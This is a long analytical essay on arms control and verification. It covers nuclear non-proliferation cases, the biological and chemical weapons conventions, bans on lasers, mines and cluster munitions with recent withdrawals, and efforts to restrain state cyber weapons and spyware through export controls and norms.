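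North Korea is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clearest failure. It joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months they found that it had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. It announced that it would withdraw, and then agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the cheating fourteen years before the test, but no government was willing to fight a war over it, with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery.

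#### Iraq: obstruction without weapons

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s without knowing about a large secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it in the same complex as the sites they visited. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sent inspectors with far greater powers, who supervised the destruction of most of what Iraq had. But Iraq concealed much of its biological programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

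By 1996 Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes, but it kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it must be hiding something. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that it was mainly hiding Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had placed its people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. The inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the organization supplied his bodyguards.

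The pattern of obstruction supports this explanation. Almost all the visits that Iraq blocked were to sites connected with Saddam's security. In captured recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Some American analysts raised this possibility at the time, but their superiors took the refusals as evidence of weapons. Iraq had concealed so much before 1991 that the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them either. By 2002 the American judgement that Iraq still had weapons programmes rested almost entirely on presumption.

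Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and there would have been no war. That is harder to believe. Saddam intended to restart his programmes once UN sanctions ended, which gave him a second reason to limit what inspectors learned. Iraq also readmitted inspectors in November 2002, under threat of invasion, and they visited palaces and found no stockpiles. They asked for more time, but the United States invaded in March 2003. By then, probably no report from inspectors would have satisfied the US government, which also wanted Saddam gone.

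#### Iran: inspectors shut out

Iran's case shows that a restriction can fail even when inspections work. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, and gave the IAEA unusually wide access. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions because President Trump thought the deal too short and too narrow. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons.

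In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and they attacked Iran again in February 2026. Inspectors have not visited the bombed sites since. The IAEA cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 strikes.

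Iran said in November 2026 that it would not discuss new inspections while the United States was threatening its nuclear sites, and demanded that the agency keep what it learned confidential. Iran has an obvious reason to fear that an inspector's report could be used to choose targets. But it would also behave this way if it were building a bomb, and as with Iraq, outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone which explanation is right.

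Iran may now leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Diao and Shadati, 2026, *Iran's Assembly of Experts Calls for Review of NPT Withdrawal*). By late November members of parliament had registered bills to withdraw. One member said that deputies were willing to pass them (Tserkovny, 2026, *Iran's Parliament Ready to Process Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty Urgently*).

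The dispute also helped prevent agreement at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed text. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The president of the conference called the result "disastrous for this regime". However, the members' obligations do not depend on these texts, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. An Iranian withdrawal would do far more damage, particularly if Saudi Arabia, which has said it would match an Iranian bomb, also left.

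### A ban broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, went further than any nuclear treaty by banning possession for every member. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Its officials considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and did not want to encourage poorer countries to acquire them.

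The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for the treaty, had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought that biological weapons had little military value and that a violation would therefore not matter much.

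The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973, two years before the convention came into force, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. By the late 1980s, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites, according to defectors and later historians. Soviet leaders seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating too. Some Soviet scientists also used the programme to get money for modern biology, in which the country had fallen behind.

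For years, other governments had only hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people living downwind. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Satellites could photograph the laboratory but not show what was happening inside, and a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

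Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev privately to avoid endangering his reforms or other arms negotiations. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the convention and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit each other's facilities. The visits ended within a few years amid disputes over access, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

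In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to repair the omission. It would require declarations of relevant facilities and allow inspectors to visit them. By 2001 they had a draft of some 200 pages, but in July the United States rejected it and said no revision would make it acceptable. The Bush administration argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

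Both objections had some basis. UN inspectors in Iraq had much wider powers than the protocol would have given anyone, and they still took four years to uncover the biological programme there. American officials had also worried about secrecy well before Bush took office. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States passed up a chance in 1991 to seek routine inspections of Soviet facilities, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. But the protocol did not have to detect every violation to be useful. A government running a programme with 60,000 employees would have had to explain many sites to visitors, and a government planning one would have had to keep it much smaller or take a greater risk of being caught.

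Later negotiations have not produced inspections either. The convention has nonetheless changed what many governments do. The United States and Britain kept their promises to give up the weapons, few countries are suspected of having programmes, and none has openly claimed a right to one. But in recent years the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and the convention gives neither government a way to prove its case.

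## Bans on chemical weapons, blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions, 1993–2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Over the next fifteen years governments also agreed to ban blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, but with much weaker verification or none. By December 2026 no government had left the chemical or laser bans, one had left the cluster munitions treaty, and five had left the mine treaty.

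### Inspecting for chemical weapons

Negotiations on chemical weapons became more urgent in the 1980s because Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. The Geneva Protocol banned using gas but not owning it, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also banned making, stockpiling and transferring it. Many poisons also have civilian uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water. The convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose.

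Each member had to declare its stocks and weapons factories and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The OPCW also routinely inspects civilian chemical plants. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within twelve hours.

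The drafters tried to ease the trade-off between transparency and security through "managed access". The host may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms in a building, which the inspectors choose. It may also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them in, which gives a violator time to remove evidence. A 1998 US law went further by letting the president refuse any inspection that threatens national security, an exception the convention does not contain. In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. Governments probably feared that an unsuccessful search would help the country they had accused.

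The destruction of declared stockpiles went better. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes in all. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, had finished in 2017. Both countries missed the convention's extended deadline of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and expensive. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

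The convention explains only part of this. In 1985, eight years before the treaty, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. But the treaty gave Russia and the United States a way to watch each other disarm, and it made rearming much harder to hide. It now has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside.

### Chemical attacks since the ban

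The OPCW's total covers only what governments declared, and some countries probably kept secret stocks, as the Irish news site The Journal noted when the United States destroyed its last chemical weapon. Syria is the clearest case. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the convention. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. International investigators later found its forces responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine at Douma in 2018.

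Syria's ally Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end the first investigation authorized to name the culprit. In 2018 the convention's members voted to give the OPCW that authority, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step did much to punish President Bashar al-Assad, who stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The United States did more to enforce the ban than either vote did, by bombing Syrian military sites after both the 2017 and 2018 attacks.

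In March 2018, Britain accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, with the nerve agent Novichok. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. The OPCW had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile less than six months before the poisoning. Western governments also blamed Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok in 2020, and the United States has accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. Russia denies all these charges.

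The Chemical Weapons Convention has dealt fairly well with large arsenals but poorly with small ones. An arsenal large enough for a war needs factories, depots and trained troops, which are much harder to conceal than the few grams of nerve agent needed for an assassination. No inspection system could reliably find such small amounts. The convention did not stop Syria from using gas, but no government since 1993 has used it on the scale that Iraq did in the 1980s.

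### A laser ban before the lasers

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty whose parties add protocols on particular weapons and decide by consensus. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, which were close to use. A Chinese company was already advertising one, and the United States had been developing another, which it cancelled that month. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, calls the protocol a major exception to the usual pattern, in which governments ban a weapon only after seeing what it does in war.

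The protocol on blinding lasers bans less than its reputation suggests. It forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not to make or own them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if this accidentally blinds someone. The protocol also has no inspectors to check whether parties comply.

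The Lieber Institute article *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), by the lawyer Natalie Nunn, takes this as a model. Nunn argues that early, narrow and technically clear bans shape what armies develop, while restrictions on weapons that armies already rely on are slow to achieve and easy to reverse. She also criticises the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons for covering only those "primarily designed" to burn, because governments can argue about what a weapon was designed for. The laser protocol also depends on the designer's purpose. It has caused less trouble, which suggests that armies have had little wish to test its limits, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from good drafting.

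Chemical weapons do not fit Nunn's pattern. Armies had used them for decades and held tens of thousands of tonnes when governments banned them, yet no member has left the treaty. The timing of a ban seems to matter less than whether the governments that have the weapon still think they need it.

### Leaving the consensus forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, whether that person is a soldier or a child, and it may still work decades after a war. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on marking and monitoring minefields, but they could not agree on a ban because any one of them could block it.

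That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Only governments that accepted the aim took a full part in the negotiations, and they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six non-governmental organisations had founded in 1992, lobbied them and helped draft the treaty. The United States asked for an exception for South Korea and a long transition period. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. Egypt and Iran still object that the treaty was negotiated outside the UN.

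The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999. It bans possessing antipersonnel mines as well as using them. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time for clearance. They may keep a few mines for training, and they may still use antivehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

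Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. Many of these bomblets fail to explode and then act like mines. The resulting treaty, signed in Oslo in December 2008, bans most such weapons but exempts some with fewer than ten bomblets, if each bomblet can find its own target and disable itself when it fails. The treaty also lets members fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, which made it easier for American allies to join.

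Neither treaty has standing inspectors. Members report each year on their stocks and minefields, and campaigners check the reports against public information and their own research. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* calls this work "civil society-based verification" but says it is not a formal inspection regime.

A border dispute in 2025 tested these arrangements. Several Thai soldiers lost feet or legs to mines near the frontier with Cambodia, and Thailand accused Cambodia of laying them. Both countries are members of the treaty, and Thailand used its procedure to request clarification through the UN Secretary-General. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British expert who examined photographs judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the Monitor's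 2026 edition still attributes the mines to "unconfirmed actors". Photographs could show that someone had broken the rule, but nobody could establish who without access to the ground.

### What the mine ban achieved

Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines now lists 12 producers, four of which appear to be active: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), 31 members have finished clearing mines from their territory. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, which held nearly 1.5 million munitions.

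The fall in mine stockpiles outside the mine treaty, which campaigners often cite, is weaker evidence of disarmament than it looks. Campaigners estimated in 1999 that countries outside the treaty held about 160 million mines, and they now put the total at less than 50 million. Nearly all of the fall comes from China, whose stock the campaign had estimated at 110 million. In 2014 China said that it had fewer than five million, but it did not explain how it had counted them, and it may have counted a container of many small mines as one. The fall may therefore be due more to errors in the first estimate than to disarmament.

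The number of people killed or injured has fallen, though nobody knows by how much. In the mid-1990s aid organisations commonly gave a rough estimate of 26,000 mine victims a year. The campaign's own records, which also include victims of other unexploded weapons, show about 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The treaty contributed by paying for clearance and ending most governments' use of mines, but several wars also ended in those years.

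The number then rose again, to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the latest total to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but that explains only part of it. Syria accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase between 2024 and 2025, as people returning after the civil war came across mines and shells left from the fighting. Syria and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the treaty, together had half of all casualties in 2025. Improvised mines, which are mostly the work of armed groups rather than governments, caused more casualties in 2024 than factory-made ones. But casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines had tripled since 2020, which does point to governments' behaviour.

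### Ukraine and the withdrawals

Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since its invasion of February 2022, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. Neither country belongs to the treaty banning cluster munitions. Ukraine belongs to the mine treaty but breached it in peacetime by missing its 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks. It still reports holding 3.4 million mines.

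The campaign sees growing signs that Ukraine has also used mines, though it does not know on what scale. Volunteers there have raised money on social media to make mines with 3D printers. One group planned to make 10,000 that were small enough for drones to drop and had no mechanism to disable them later. A ban on possessing mines is hard to verify when a workshop can make them from plastic and a little explosive.

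In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty until the war ended. It argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed since it joined, because Russia had invaded despite promising in 1994 not to attack. The campaign to ban mines replies that the treaty forbids them "under any circumstances" and has no provision for suspension. A member may withdraw, but the withdrawal does not take effect while that member is at war. The drafters had clearly foreseen that a country would be most tempted to leave when under attack. Ukraine's case is sympathetic, but if other members accepted it, the treaty would bind them only in peacetime.

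Other members that border Russia were not at war and could leave lawfully with six months' notice. Lithuania became the first country ever to leave the cluster treaty, arguing that it needed these weapons to deter Russia. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then recommended leaving the mine treaty too. They said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later. The mine treaty dates below come from the UN notifications listed by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

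| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

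All five withdrawals from the mine treaty are now in force. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will make antipersonnel mines, and by the time Poland left it was preparing to lay them along its eastern border, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. The treaty has gained three members since early 2025: the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, puts the total at 162 in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

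No more countries have withdrawn from the cluster munitions treaty, which has 124 members according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). But civilian casualties from these weapons rose in 2025, and *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (Carey, 2026) attributes the rise to those wars.

### Whether the bans changed the great powers

Supporters of the Ottawa method argue that by making a weapon shameful, a ban can restrain even the powers that reject it. Project Ploughshares suggests that negotiating a ban can also lower a weapon's perceived military value, and says that mines and cluster bombs, "once considered indispensable, are now widely rejected".

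The best evidence is the trade in mines. China, India, Russia and the United States all announced moratoriums on exports, although none of them joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Between 1999 and late 2024, the campaign to ban mines never conclusively documented one government supplying antipersonnel mines to another. But the American moratorium dates from October 1992, five years before the treaty, and public revulsion at mines probably produced both the moratorium and the treaty.

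The United States has also hardly used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and for years it was the largest donor to mine clearance, but its policy on mines has changed repeatedly. The campaign to ban landmines took it off the list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after President Trump relaxed the rules, and removed it again in 2022, when President Biden banned production and limited use to the Korean peninsula. In November 2024 Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the mine ban treaty. US policy on cluster munitions has also shifted. In 2008, weeks after other governments agreed the text of the cluster munitions treaty, the Pentagon promised to stop using its least reliable types by the end of 2018. It dropped the promise in 2017, and in 2023 the United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine.

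The mine treaty has had no obvious effect on how Russia fights. Russia kept developing new mines, and some of those it has used in Ukraine carry manufacturing dates as late as 2021. In 2024, after abstaining for many years, it was the only country to vote against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty.

The claim is partly right. The stigma reduced what the great powers sold and what the United States was willing to use, at a time when they did not badly need mines. When mines and cluster munitions seemed likely to affect a major war, the stigma did not stop Russia from using them or the United States from supplying them. The United States did have to explain its mine transfers, because at least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but it went ahead with them.

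### Whether the bans depend on feeling safe

The withdrawals seem to support the view that humanitarian bans last only while members feel safe. All five countries border Russia and joined the mine treaty between 2003 and 2012, when few Europeans expected a major war. Of the five, only Lithuania had ever joined the cluster treaty.

But fear does not explain the timing well. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the Finnish armed forces said they did not regard antipersonnel mines as critical. In January 2024 Latvia's commander advised against leaving the treaty, because modern weapons worked better, mines did little against armoured infantry, and soldiers would have to watch the minefields day and night. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told parliament that "there is currently no need for us to withdraw". Three months later the ministers recommended withdrawal. When Finland's prime minister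 announced the decision to withdraw, he said the country faced no immediate military threat.

The United States had become a less certain ally in those three months, while the danger from Russia had not grown much. Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine two weeks before the ministers' statement. The Baltic states may also have found it easier to leave together, and a joint withdrawal sent Russia a signal whether or not the mines were useful. It is unclear from the governments' statements which of these reasons mattered most.

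Other members have stayed despite similar dangers. Norway also borders Russia and remains in both the mine and cluster munitions treaties. Lebanon joined the mine treaty after Israel and Hezbollah fought a war on its territory in 2024, though its main experience of mines is having to clear them. Countries seem to leave when they feel insecure and their governments also believe that the banned weapon would help defend them. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states all remain in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although they border Russia, which the United States accuses of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

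## State cyber weapons and the rules made for them, 1991–2026

Unlike the mines and gas shells banned in the 1990s, which somebody has to make, store and move, cyber weapons are software. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the term to programs designed to disrupt computer systems or get into them without permission. They find that states have never agreed to forbid developing or using such programs. Governments have instead tried looser controls, starting with American limits on encryption exports, which were already hard to enforce by 1991.

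### Why software is hard to limit

Most cyber weapons rely on an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Security researchers call the flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it, in which case no fix exists.

The naval treaties could limit the number of battleships because each one took years to build. A program can be copied almost effortlessly, so a cap on copies would have no effect. A state that deleted its copies also could not prove that it had disarmed, since it might have kept one on a memory stick. A bomb destroys itself when it goes off, but attack code often stays on the computers it infects, where the victim's engineers can study it, adapt it and use it against somebody else.

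An inspector who found attack code in a laboratory would have trouble telling whether it was meant for attack or defense. Attackers and defenders both use Nmap, a free program that scans networks for weak points. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a bank's security team may need the latest attack tools to find weaknesses in its own network.

The transparency–security trade-off is also unusually severe for cyber weapons. American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk could measure a missile without learning how to stop it. A state that showed inspectors a zero-day would be giving it up, because their government could report the flaw to the software's maker, who would fix it. The fix may be slow, though. Max Smeets, a researcher at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, reports in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022) that makers of industrial control systems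 take an average of 150 days to fix a flaw. Their customers can take much longer to install the fix.

### Encryption as a munition, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Although it is a means of protection, the United States classed it as a munition for decades because good encryption abroad made it harder for the National Security Agency (NSA) to listen to foreign communications. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

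The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and making a stronger version for the home market was expensive. Diffie and Landau think that by the 1990s the government valued the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one.

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year. During that time MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not try to stop the book, since the First Amendment strongly protects books, and it later dropped the case without giving a reason.

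The government then tried a series of compromises. In 1992 it agreed to quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break. In 1993 the government proposed a stronger standard, known as Clipper, that would let it decrypt messages, but few people adopted it. In 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

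In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the length of an encryption key would no longer decide which products companies could export. New rules followed on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale and kept the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

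Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat mainly to the internet, which created huge civilian demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which often had no single manufacturer for officials to regulate. Politics also played a part. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees, and European governments had grown suspicious of American motives after learning of Echelon, a surveillance network that intercepted commercial communications. The courts were less decisive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that judges disagreed about whether the First Amendment protected encryption code.

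Diffie and Landau judge that export controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years, though for most of that time armies and governments were almost the only buyers of encryption. Some of the harm outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak encryption that companies had built for export in the 1990s.

The remaining American controls on encryption exports are mostly paperwork. Exporters can classify most products themselves and report them once a year, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*. According to the law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*, Israel went further and revoked its 1974 encryption order, effective March 2026.

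### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The next attempt dealt with spying software. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, campaigners discovered that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods to control. Each member decides which exports to license. In 2013 the group added "intrusion software" to the list (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

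The definition of intrusion software covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and also either extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to the products that operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the kits that companies sell to police forces, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

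The clause on technology alarmed security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove that it is real and sends it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in 2015, it said that sending an exploit abroad or sharing one with a foreign national could require a licence. This might have slowed the reporting of flaws and left phones less secure, including those of the dissidents the rule was meant to help. Security companies, including Symantec and FireEye, objected that the definition also covered ordinary protective software.

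The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In December 2016 American negotiators failed to persuade the other members to narrow the wording, but they succeeded a year later. The revised entry covers software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and it exempts people who are reporting flaws or responding to an attack. A contributor to The Hill wrote that the security industry could "breathe easier". Hinck was less sure, because the broad definition of intrusion software had not changed. The United States put its own version into force in 2022.

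The controls probably did not stop many sales, because their strictness depended on the government issuing the licences. Italy gave a general export licence to Hacking Team, a Milan company, and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked emails had exposed the company's customers. Israel, where several of the leading spyware companies began, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though its law automatically adopts the arrangement's control lists.

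The intrusion software entries are still in force in 2026, but the Wassenaar Arrangement now has difficulty adding anything important to its lists, because its 42 members, including Russia, decide by consensus. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia vetoed several additions, so a growing number of states adopted them on their own. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes. The European Union has put the blocked items on its own list, an approach often called "Wassenaar minus one" (Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026)). The EU updated its list again in September, mostly with equipment for making and using advanced chips (The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026)).

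### The United Nations norms

American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons as early as 1996. Russia then proposed cyberspace disarmament treaties at the UN several times, and the United States opposed them.

In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. States should also try to stop harmful tools from spreading and report software flaws responsibly. Five months after the agreement, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

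The next group of experts ended its work in 2017 without agreeing on how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyber attacks. In March 2021 all UN members endorsed the norms, but Vaynman and Volpe note that these are non-binding and contain no provision for verification. In July 2025 the members agreed to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent forum for discussing the norms, starting in 2026, but the norms remain voluntary.

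Smeets thinks much of the restraint between states has other origins. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he attributes it partly to intelligence services learning over many years, from each other's behaviour, what was off limits, and partly to governments telling each other directly what they would not tolerate.

### The US–China pledge of 2015

The clearest example of such direct signalling is the pledge Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. It would not have prohibited the theft of more than 21 million people's personnel records from a US federal agency, probably by Chinese hackers, which the United States had learned of that summer.

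Nine months later the security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the best-known evidence on whether China was complying. FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were working from China or in China's interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

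The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also saw mainly what happened on its customers' networks, so its counts would have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. Nor can the monthly counts all be new break-ins, because Lawfare, an American legal site, describes a range of 60 to 70 a month in 2014, and five such months would exceed the total of 262. FireEye must have counted a long intrusion again in every month it lasted, so part of the fall may mean that victims were removing intruders sooner.

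It is also unclear how much of the activity was commercial theft. The count included intrusions into government bodies, and FireEye acknowledged that some stolen data, such as navigation technology, could be as useful to an army as to a company. Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks after the pledge, although in several of these cases FireEye saw no data being taken.

FireEye attributed the decline to several causes. Xi was centralising the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. American companies had published detailed accounts of Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and just before Xi's visit newspapers reported that sanctions were coming. Some Obama officials took the decline as proof that their methods had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The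 Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The timing fits the indictments better than the pledge, which probably resulted from the same pressure.

The improvement did not last. By late 2018, during a trade war between the two countries, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise. That December the Justice Department charged two men who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusation. Neither government has formally withdrawn from the pledge, but it no longer seems to restrain anyone.

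### Commercial spyware

Governments that cannot build their own hacking tools can buy commercial spyware, which lets them read the messages on a target's phone or switch on its microphone. The best-known is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought commercial spyware over the previous decade. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against criminals and terrorists, but researchers have repeatedly found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians.

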